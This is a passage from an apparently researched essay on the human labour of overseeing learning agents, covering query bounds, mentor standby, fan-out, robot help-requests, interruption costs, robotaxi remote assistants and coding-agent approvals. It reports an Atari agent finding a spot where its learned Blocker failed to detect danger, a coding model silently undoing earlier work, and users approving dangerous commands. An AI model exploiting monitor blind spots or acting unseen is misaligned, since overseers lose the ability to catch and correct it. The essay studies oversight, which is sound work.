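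If the agent needs prompt answers, the mentor must stand by until someone can tell that the last query has come, even if the total is bounded. With a cap of 500, the mentor can leave once the count reaches 500, but if the agent stops asking at 480, the mentor may wait forever. The manager of the purchasing agent can leave as soon as only one rulebook remains on the agent's list. If the query probability is known to fall like 1/t² and the agent takes 1,000 steps a second, a mentor who leaves after one day has about a one in 86 million chance of missing a query. Dismissing the mentor once the agent seems good enough also ends standby, but it gives up the guarantees that depend on the mentor.

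### When a person has to watch every step

These calculations assume that the agent knows when to ask. If a person has to decide when to step in, the labour depends on everything that person watches. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch agents learn three Atari games and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe", an outcome the researchers had chosen to forbid. The records of these decisions then served to train a program, the Blocker, that took over from the person. The human time is

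C = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training).

In Pong, these numbers were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four hours. Handling the 120 catastrophes alone would have taken 96 seconds.

The formula also implies that a better agent can take more of its overseer's time. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing them would take at least a year. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reduces the watching time by sometimes starting the agent next to an obstacle, which makes dangerous actions more common. There, each label took about 0.1 seconds,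 and the overseer watched for three to five hours per task.

In the Atari experiments, the person stopped watching once the Blocker did well on held-out examples, but this test did not reliably show that it was safe to stop. No catastrophe followed in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker worked until the agent had played 16 million frames and found a position at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent's death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

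### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers measure a related quantity, fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), propose the equation

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after a command. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with one robot, including choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes.

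Olsen and Wood tested their equation with volunteers who steered simulated robots through mazes. The fan-out was about 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a short route. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. Fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when robots that could bounce off obstacles moved five times as fast, because they ran into trouble sooner.

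In the one-year example, the activity time is the interval between queries, and the interaction time is one minute. Under the √T bound, the fan-out is 0.3 after the first day and 5.9 after a year. It keeps growing without limit, even though the total number of queries also grows without limit. At a constant speed, a falling query rate lets one mentor serve more agents.

Fan-out is an upper limit because queries can arrive while the mentor is handling another. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds to the calculation the time vehicles wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed the problem. In the paper's simulation of unmanned aircraft, this lowered the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. The paper also cites studies in which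 operators performed much worse when busy more than 70% of the time. After a year, four of the √T agents would keep a mentor busy about 68% of the time.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait when tasks arrive at random:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × (average time per task).

Here ρ is the share of time the mentor is busy, and c² measures how much the tasks vary in length. Suppose c² is 1 and a mentor serves five of the agents after a year. The mentor is busy 84% of the time, and an average query waits more than five minutes for a one-minute answer. A sixth agent would bring the load to 1,460 minutes of answers a day, more than the 1,440 minutes in a day, and the queue would grow without limit if that load continued. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that overloaded reviewers have a reason to check less, because each check delays everything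 else, so a busy hour can make answers less reliable as well as later.

Averages can hide such hours. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measures how much help individual robots needed and calculates that ten robots would occupy an operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many robots call at once. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for an answer with the time in which an action can still be undone. If nobody can answer within that time, the agent must treat the action as forbidden. Designers therefore have to choose the rule for asking together with the number of people on duty.

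Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a rule by Halfin and Whitt that spare staff grows with the square root of the load. If queries keep 100 mentors busy on average, about ten extra mentors give some protection against random peaks. If queries keep 10,000 busy, about 100 extra are needed. Bernstein and colleagues find the same advantage when several employers share one pool of workers.

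### Charging for each call to an expert

Designers can also build a penalty for each query into the agent's objective. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that receives questions and must give each one the right label, such as the right standard answer. It can call an expert who is always right, or guess and never learn whether it was right. In the experiments, a correct guess scores 1, a call scores −1 and a wrong guess scores −10. The comparator knows every label without calling the expert, so each call adds 2 to the regret and each wrong guess adds 11. Low regret here therefore also means few calls, unlike in work where the comparator is also penalized for advice.

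The system represents each question as a point in a space of d dimensions, and questions with similar meanings lie close together. Réveillard and colleagues assume that the questions with a given label fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. They propose three algorithms:

- CHC (Conservative Hull-based Classifier) draws the smallest convex region around the questions to which the expert has given each label. It guesses only if a new question falls inside one of these regions, so it never makes a mistake.
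- CC (Center-based Classifier) calls the expert on every question until it has a good estimate of the centre of each label's questions. From then on, it always chooses the nearest centre and never calls again.
- GHC (Generalized Hull-based Classifier) works like CHC but also guesses when a question lies much closer to one region than to any other. A threshold sets how much closer it must be.

CHC's regret comes entirely from calls. In d dimensions, it grows like (log T)^d if the questions are random and spread over the whole space. In one dimension, the expected number of calls is at most 2N ln(T + 1) for N labels. With two labels and the 31.5 billion steps of the one-year example, this bound is 97 calls. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order log T in one dimension. The questions must be random because, as in the secret price example, an opponent who chose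 them could force regret proportional to T.

The bound is much weaker when the dimension d is large. Ignoring constants, (ln T)^d exceeds the number of steps in the one-year example once d reaches 8. The language models in the experiments represent questions in 784 to 4,096 dimensions. CHC begins to save many calls only when the number of questions is exponential in d. For shorter runs, with T at most e^d, CC has regret of order N log N if the labels are equally common and their questions form well-separated clusters.

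GHC has no proven regret bound, but it had the lowest regret in a test on Quora questions from 1,103 groups. The best thresholds were high, so the system did well by guessing often. CC's regret grew almost in proportion to T in this test because the run was too short for the number of labels.

A charge per call can cover answering and switching, but not standby. CHC may call at any time, however rarely, so its expert has to remain available. CC's expert can leave once CC has estimated the centres, because CC then signals that it will make no further calls. An owner who pays for standby might therefore prefer CC even if it needs more calls.

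### Ten thousand agents that share what they learn

If M agents learn separately and each makes √T queries, the total is M√T. If they pool everything they learn and act like one agent running for M × T steps, the total is √(MT). *Distributed Bandit Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2019) proves a similar result for regret in a task without a mentor, where agents repeatedly choose among the same K actions with random rewards. Agents that exchange almost no information have total regret of order M√(KT), while agents that share information effectively reduce it to about √(MKT). The amount of data they must exchange to do this does not depend on T.

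The table applies the same reasoning to queries, for 10,000 agents that each take a million steps. It leaves out constant factors.

| Query count of a single agent | Separate learning | Pooled learning | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cap of 500 | 5,000,000 | 500 | 10,000-fold |
| ln T | 138,000 | 23 | 6,000-fold |
| √T | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100-fold |
| T^(5/6) | 1,000,000,000 | 215,000,000 | 4.6-fold |
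| 1% of T | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | none |

Pooling helps most when the query count grows slowly. It would save only about a fifth of the queries under the T^(41/42) bound that Plaut and colleagues proved for ten-dimensional inputs.

Under a √T query bound, pooling reduces the answering time from about 167,000 hours to 1,670. If the agents take one step a second, the run lasts 11.6 days, and six mentors working around the clock could answer every query, whereas separate learning would need 600. If the agents take 1,000 steps a second, the run lasts 17 minutes and needs 6,000 mentors even with pooling.

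At that speed, the agents could not achieve the pooled count anyway. With one-minute answers, the fleet would take 600 million steps before the first answer arrived, and thousands of agents might ask the same question by then. Designers could start a few agents first and add the others once queries become rare. A later change affecting the whole fleet, such as a new tax rule for all purchasing agents, could still produce thousands of queries at once.

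### Output, scarce hours and machine speed

One view is that only the query rate matters, because an agent's output grows with T. In the one-year example under √T, each hour the mentor spends answering supports about 560,000 steps on the first day and an average of 10.7 million over the whole year. If every step earns the same amount and the owner can always hire mentors at the same wage, the cost of answers becomes a negligible share of earnings, even though the total cost grows without limit.

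This argument does not apply to standby time, because an agent with its own mentor on call uses one on-call hour for every 3.6 million steps, however rarely it queries the mentor. Standby time per step falls only if the mentor serves more agents, does other work while waiting, or stops being on call.

The opposite view, that only the total matters because human hours are scarce, is right for help that does not renew. At √T queries, 2,000 purchased hours of answers would last 167 days. But a salaried mentor's hours do renew. Answering queries would take about 1,230 hours in the second year and about 940 in the third, so one full-time mentor could handle those years if the queries can wait for office hours. The weekly load depends on the current query rate and the number of steps the agent takes in a week.

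A vanishing rate therefore protects the mentor only if the machines do not speed up too much. Suppose faster hardware quadruples an agent's total number of steps every year. Under √T, the query rate then halves every year while the total number of queries doubles. Under ln T, each year adds about 1.4 queries, and a fixed cap is unaffected. The number of queries also depends on the starting speed. In its first year, a √T agent makes about 5,600 queries at one step a second but 5.6 million at a million steps a second. A ln T agent makes about 17 at the slower speed and 31 at the faster one.

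Discounting future hours gives even an endless series of queries a finite total. At a discount rate of 5% a year, answering every query is equivalent to about 11,700 hours today for the √T agent and 27 minutes for the ln T agent. A finite total doesn't prove that the burden is small, because an agent that asked on 1% of its steps would also have one, of about 105 million hours. Keeping someone on call forever is equivalent to about 175,000 hours today, far more than answering the queries of either the √T or the ln T agent.

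The discount has to be based on calendar time, but Kosoy's agent discounts its rewards per step. At 1,000 steps a second, an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead plans for only ten seconds. To match a discount rate of 5% a year, it would have to look about 630 billion steps ahead, which would make Kosoy's bound on its queries about 90 times as large.

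## Experiments with learning agents and with the people they call

The calculations so far mostly assume that every query burdens the mentor equally. Robotics researchers have tested this by counting mentors' actions when robots call them, and psychologists have measured how interruptions and sudden handovers affect people. Their results suggest that the number of queries can be a poor measure of the mentor's burden, and that a query may be more burdensome after a long period without one.

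### Fewer interruptions, longer answers

A mentor who takes control of a robot usually keeps it for several steps. Each of those steps is a query, and an unbroken series of them is an intervention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the mentor as

burden = L × (number of context switches) + (number of queries).

A context switch is a handover in either direction, and L is the time it takes, measured in robot actions. Ten interventions of two steps each contain 20 queries in total, as do two interventions of ten steps each, but the burden is 20L + 20 in the first case and 4L + 20 in the second.

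SafeDAgger, an earlier method, hands control to the mentor when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the mentor's, and returns it to the robot as soon as the classifier no longer predicts this. LazyDAgger hands over control in the same way, but returns it only when the robot's proposed action is close to the mentor's actual action.

Hoque and colleagues compared SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with ten trials for each method. With SafeDAgger, the robot made 34 queries with 53 switches and folded the cloth twice. With LazyDAgger, it made 43 queries with 21 switches and folded the cloth eight times. The query rate rose from 24% to 48%, partly because successful trials were shorter. But if a switch takes as long as ten actions, the burden fell from 564 to 253. The robot had stopped learning before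 these trials, so they could not be used to test whether its queries would decline as it learned.

LazyDAgger's advantage depends on how long a switch takes. In one simulated walking task, it reduced the burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. A mentor who has to walk over to the robot might easily need that long, but one already at the controls might not.

A limit on interventions can also hide a large number of queries. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the mentor choose the share of steps on which the robot may start an intervention. The robot calls for help when a situation is unfamiliar or it predicts that it will fail, and it adjusts its thresholds to match the chosen share. This limit is a target rate, so a run twice as long allows about twice as many interventions.

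They set the budget at 1% and had a person help a simulated robot arm place a ring over a peg. The person supplied 2,687 steps of demonstrations before training began. The table gives totals for 10,000 training steps with each method. In HG-DAgger, the person watches continuously and decides when to take over.

| Method | Interventions | Queries | Query rate | Success without help after training |
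|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 15% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 10% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 42% | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger stayed within its budget, starting interventions on 0.84% of steps, but the person chose the action on 42% of steps. It needed about as many interventions as LazyDAgger but four times as many queries, and it produced the most capable robot.

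Whether the ThriftyDAgger robot asked for less help after training depends on the measure. Between training and later use, interventions per successful episode rose from 0.88 to 1.35, while queries fell from 43.6 to 21.3. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, interventions fell from 1.42 to 0.40 and queries from 15.2 to 1.5.

### Do agents ask less as they learn?

With many robots, one measure of progress is how much work the fleet completes for each unit of mentor time. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, call this the return on human effort:

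return = (M/N) × (total reward) / (1 + total mentor time),

where M is the number of mentors, N is the number of robots, and each completed task earns a reward of 1. Like fan-out, the return can keep rising while total mentor time grows without limit. It levels off if the robots need help on a fixed share of steps.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten mentors, the best method sent mentors to stuck robots first, then to the most uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives and rose during the run. Hoque and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the robots learned when to stop asking. The mentors were programs that could switch between robots instantly, so the measure leaves out the switching time that LazyDAgger is designed to save.

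The gains were smaller in a physical test with four robot arms and two people. The people chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, which left the robots uncertain in situations where they needed no help.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, found a clearer decline with simulated robots that can get permanently stuck, for example by pushing a peg off the table. The robot calls for a reset when it judges it cannot recover by itself. During the reset, the mentor also labels some earlier situations as reversible or irreversible.

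The robot needs few of these labels, because every situation after the first irreversible one is irreversible too. It asks about the middle of its record, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible, and so on. For a record of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 questions. In a maze task, 3,260 labels were enough to classify 200,000 situations.

In two tasks with objects on a table, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, about one per 25,000 steps, and the number of resets levelled off during training. They also asked for 1,021 and 2,083 labels, or about 13 and 17 per reset. A low number of resets can be a bad sign, because Xie and colleagues warn that a robot that first gets stuck late in training may fail to recognize the problem and wait a long time before it calls.

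More recent work has moved to real robots that call an operator themselves. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares each robot's behaviour with human demonstrations and calls an idle operator when the two differ too much. The experiments covered four tasks, such as folding a towel, in three rounds with further training in between. Over the rounds, the share of human intervention fell more than twice as much as with earlier methods that needed a full-time observer. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also reports a steady decline in requests as agents improve, but its experiments used simulated driving and grid worlds, without human mentors.

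Another way to reduce interventions is to ask easier questions first. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) requests a takeover only if none of the actions it is considering would achieve the task, even after a clarification. In a task with a cup, its intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot called whenever its internal models disagreed. The 0.06 rate excludes clarifications, so it understates how often the mentor answers the robot.

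### Expert calls that end with training

*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) uses an expert only during training. A language model attempts each training task eight times, and the method looks for situations where different attempts took different actions. It scores each situation by the mutual information between action and outcome, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. If four attempts take one action and get one result, and the other four take a different action and get a different result, the score is 1 bit. If all eight get the same result, the score is 0, and the expert's help is more useful elsewhere.

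The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions in a single call and writes a short rule. The model then tries the tasks again with the rule, and the expert revises it. Ten rounds therefore take ten calls, and the model needs none at test time. Across four models and four sets of tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one call and 11.7 points in the best round. The second figure somewhat overstates the gain, because it is the best of several noisy results.

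Ten calls may still mean a lot of work, because one call can contain evidence from dozens of tasks that a person would have to read. The expert in these experiments was another language model, Claude Opus, so how long a person would take is unknown. How decisions are chosen may also matter less than the calls themselves, because random selection did about as well after one round in the final comparison.

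Liu and colleagues also tested a version that consults the expert after deployment, on up to a fixed share of tasks. In 15 of 16 settings, it performed best among the methods they compared. But its total calls can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas the training version stops calling the expert when training ends.

Some help recurs however much an agent has learned. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in materials science, separates human interventions into two kinds. Technical corrections, such as which hardware to use for large calculations, become reusable instructions, so each is needed only once. Strategic oversight is needed in every run. If the corrections take C hours in total and each run takes R hours of oversight, n runs take C + nR hours, and the average per run falls towards R rather than zero.

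### What an interruption costs

The one-year example assumed that a mentor needs five minutes to get back to other work after a query. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz recorded the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. After an email or instant message alert, people spent about 10 minutes on the interruption and took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. They did other useful work during some of that time, so not all of it was lost.

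Even a very short query can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 people carry out steps in a fixed order on a computer. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

Interruptions do not always slow people down, though. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of emails. The people they interrupted finished sooner, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. A measure of burden that counts only minutes would treat this as a gain.

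Hoque and colleagues measured the effect of robots' requests directly. Ten people supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them. They handled an average of 22 interventions and found 17.7 pairs of cards with SafeDAgger, compared with 8 interventions and 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger.

Much of this difference comes from people having more time to play, because they spent 234 steps on the robots with SafeDAgger and 179 with ThriftyDAgger. They also found more pairs per free step with ThriftyDAgger, about 0.19 compared with 0.15 for SafeDAgger. Fewer interruptions may explain part of that improvement, but LazyDAgger needed only 10 interventions and people found 0.16 pairs per free step with it.

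Questions that can wait may be less of a burden. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can keep searching for an answer after asking and withdraw its question if it finds one before the person replies. Coordinating these decisions across several agents reduced the average total cost by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model also shows that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, so making it easier for agents to wait can lead to more queries.

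### Answers after a long silence

A mentor who has not heard from an agent for months may have forgotten how it works or what it was doing. Research on automated vehicles and aircraft gives some idea of the effect. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

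*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so practice appears to help. A mentor who rarely hears from an agent gets less practice.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots who were used to highly automated flight in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An agent's mentor mostly needs mental skills, because a good answer depends on understanding the situation.

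A moderate reduction in requests does not necessarily slow people down. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked its labels for detected objects. The robot called them an average of 17.0 times in ten minutes with a fixed alert rule and 10.7 times with a rule learned from earlier data. Recovery after an alert took 14.0 seconds under the fixed rule and 11.0 under the learned one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

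The learned rule did not change during the session, so the experiment compares two rules and does not show a decline over time. It also covers only a narrow range of alert rates, from one every 35 seconds to one every 56 seconds, so it provides little evidence about a mentor who hears from an agent twice a year.

If answers do take longer as the gap since the last query grows, a vanishing query rate reduces the mentor's time by less than it reduces the number of queries. In the one-year example, at one minute per answer, answering the √T agent takes 155 hours on the first day and 4 on the last, a 39-fold reduction. If each answer on the last day takes five minutes because the mentor is out of practice, that day's answers take 20 hours, about an eightfold reduction.

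The effect on long-run growth depends on how steeply the burden of a query rises with the gap before it. The gaps between queries add up to roughly T, so if each query's burden were proportional to the gap before it, the total burden would be proportional to T however rarely the agent asked. If each query's burden grew with the square root of the gap, the total for an agent that makes about √T queries by time T would grow like T^(3/4).

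This growth has a limit, because a mentor never needs more time than it takes to relearn the job from scratch. If relearning takes 40 hours, each query takes at most 40 hours plus the time to answer it. The total time then grows at most in proportion to the number of queries, so a lifetime cap on queries still limits the mentor's total time.

### Being asked and having to notice

Rare problems are hard for people to spot unaided. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

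Some of these misses come from answering too quickly. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses became much less common when people could correct their previous response. This suggests giving a mentor a short time to undo an approval.

The results of Wolfe and colleagues apply most directly to people who monitor a system. When an agent asks for help, its mentor knows where to look and doesn't have to notice the problem first. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, people reported the highest workload in a session without any alerts, at 51.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 43.8 under the fixed rule and 39.5 under the learned one. Several said that alerts spared them from watching the robot continuously, so an agent that never asks may burden its mentor more than one that asks ten times.

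People who monitor agents also make mistakes about when and how to step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people watched simulated robots learn three tasks and intervened when they thought it necessary, usually after progress had stalled. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a coding system that runs without a person in normal operation and reports that it takes 30 to 60 minutes of human time a week. People most often stepped in because a language model had silently undone earlier work while combining two versions of the code. The system did not ask for help in these cases, so someone had to notice the damage.

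The rare-target problem can still affect a mentor who is asked, if most queries are harmless. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 1,000 orders, ten of which are bad, and the manager has to review each one. At the miss rates from the picture search, the manager would overlook three of the ten. If the agent sent only 20 orders for review, including all ten bad ones, the manager would overlook fewer than one on average.

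Asking less often can thus make the mentor's answers more reliable, if the agent selects the right cases. In this example, the agent has to send the manager more than about three-quarters of the bad orders, or more of them will get through than if the manager had checked all 1,000 orders.

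## What robotaxis, coding agents and an AI prescriber show

The experiments counted queries and measured their effects directly. Companies that run similar systems commercially publish less, often a staffing level or a percentage instead of a count. Still, there is enough public data on robotaxis, coding agents and an AI in Utah that prescribes acne treatments to compare them with the theory.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

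A driverless vehicle can ask a remote assistant for advice when it meets something unusual. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora's trucks do this. A truck that meets an unusual road closure sends a request and follows the assistant's suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. The document answers questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026.

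The robotaxi company Waymo reported that month, in *Advice, not control* (2026), that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. They support 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant, which provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staffed hours a week, so each staffed hour supports at least 34 rides and 340 miles. If assistants work 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 294 of them.

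These ratios measure standby capacity, because an assistant is on duty for the whole shift whether or not a car sends a request. In its reply to Markey, Waymo explains that assistants work from a common pool and do not watch particular vehicles. Each request goes to a free assistant with the right training, who usually handles it in seconds and then returns to the pool.

The same 70 assistants and 3,000 cars are consistent with very different request rates. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, the fleet makes one request about every 6 miles when the assistants are busy half the time, and one about every 280 miles when they are busy 1% of the time.

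The figures limit help to at most 106 seconds of assistants' time for the average ride, so people cannot be driving the cars remotely for most of the journey. A post on Human Progress argues that the cars must therefore handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. That is plausible, but a car that requested 30 seconds of help on every ride would also fit the figures.

Waymo also needs assistants for reasons other than the average number of requests. Its 70 assistants include a team that responds to collisions and arranges towing, and it runs four sites so that others can take over if one fails. Regulation can affect staffing even more. According to the same post, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Under that rule, a fleet of 3,000 would need about 1,000 operators on duty even if its cars never sent a request.

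Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety claims, doubts that robotaxi companies will soon be able to stop keeping remote assistants on standby. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) suggests that companies keep expecting these assistants to become unnecessary within months, and argues that they were wrong a year earlier and are still wrong. Standby ends only when the cars need no help at all, so a falling request rate would not settle this dispute.

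### A lower rate per mile, but no published count

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures are not comparable without standard definitions. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but not to publishing one company's figures over time.

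Waymo said that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. It tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but treats the numbers as trade secrets. It also argued that the raw count is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Those requests are not queries in the sense used here, since the car acts alone. The number of requests that assistants answer would be a better measure of the burden, but Waymo withheld that too.

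Even a large fall in requests per mile may not reduce the total. Suppose a fleet makes one request every 50 miles and drives four million miles a week, which gives 80,000 requests a week. If the rate halves while the miles double, the total stays at 80,000. If the rate falls by only 30% while the miles double, the total rises by 40%. Waymo's claim could therefore be true even if its assistants have more work, or if the rate eventually stops falling.

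Motional, another robotaxi company, gave more specific figures that are also hard to interpret. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. These percentages alone don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. It fell by about 89% if the number of other interactions stayed the same, but it could also have stayed constant while other interactions became more than nine times as common.

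A simple count would also combine very different tasks. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

The accuracy of the answers matters as well as their number. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo designs its cars to refuse unsafe suggestions, but this safeguard did not prevent the error.

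Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas served by Waymo by 1 September, up from six cities in February, and notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. If Waymo did provide four million trips a month, it would need about 160 assistants on duty to keep the February ratio. If 70 were still enough, that would suggest that each ride takes less of their work, or that they had much idle time in February. Establishing either would require a newer staffing figure.

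### When coding agents stop and when users stop them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs software on their behalf. It covers three kinds of human involvement: users can approve actions in advance, the agent can stop to ask a question, and users can interrupt it. Only the agent's questions closely match the queries in the theory. At the time of the study, approval prompts came from a default setting that required permission for every action, and interruptions depend on a person noticing something.

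Experienced users approved fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

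Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, the number of approval prompts would fall, but the user would still spend time watching, which no query count includes and the study does not measure. Anthropic also mentions other possible reasons for the interruptions, such as harder tasks.

The study compares users with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it was published five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

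The agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. An agent that becomes more capable may therefore ask more questions overall if people then give it harder work.

The reasons for stopping suggest which questions could disappear. In 35% of stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches. An agent that remembered the user's preferences might need to do this less. Another 12% of stops were requests for passwords or other access, which may recur with every new system, however much the agent has learned.

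Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence that people can get better results while intervening less. If the number of sessions had doubled, though, total interventions would have risen by 22%.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports on a mode in which a second program reviews risky actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and can often find a safer way without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats include an interruption to the user. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of chats and the second a share of actions. If a chat contained 20 actions and each was equally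 likely to cause an interruption, 7% of chats would correspond to about 0.4% of actions.

### Approval by habit

A person who answers an approval prompt has spent time on it but may not have checked anything. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can't infer carelessness from that rate alone, since a careful user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were acceptable.

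A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid developers each worked through a session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

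Paid testers may have had less to lose than programmers working on their own systems, so everyday users might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Willison finds it credible that auto mode is safer than constant approval, but would like more independent confirmation. He suggests an attacker could hide malicious code in a software package that looks ordinary, and he doubts any version of auto mode could prevent this.

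Approval counts as oversight only to the extent that the user's answer depends on what the agent proposes. If users refuse 7% of all prompts and 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, they are only about twice as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an average one. These figures come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most approvals provide little protection, even though they take the user's time and attention.

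The theorems do not cover this failure. Kosoy's agent, for example, is safe because its mentor is assumed never to enter a trap, and a person who approves clearly dangerous commands violates that assumption. Asking such a person more often would not make the agent much safer. The laboratory findings on rare targets suggest that fewer, better-chosen prompts might help. Anthropic similarly argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety.

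On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. This should sharply reduce the number of approvals users give, but the reduction would come from a change in the product's settings.

### Five hundred patients, then a weekly sample

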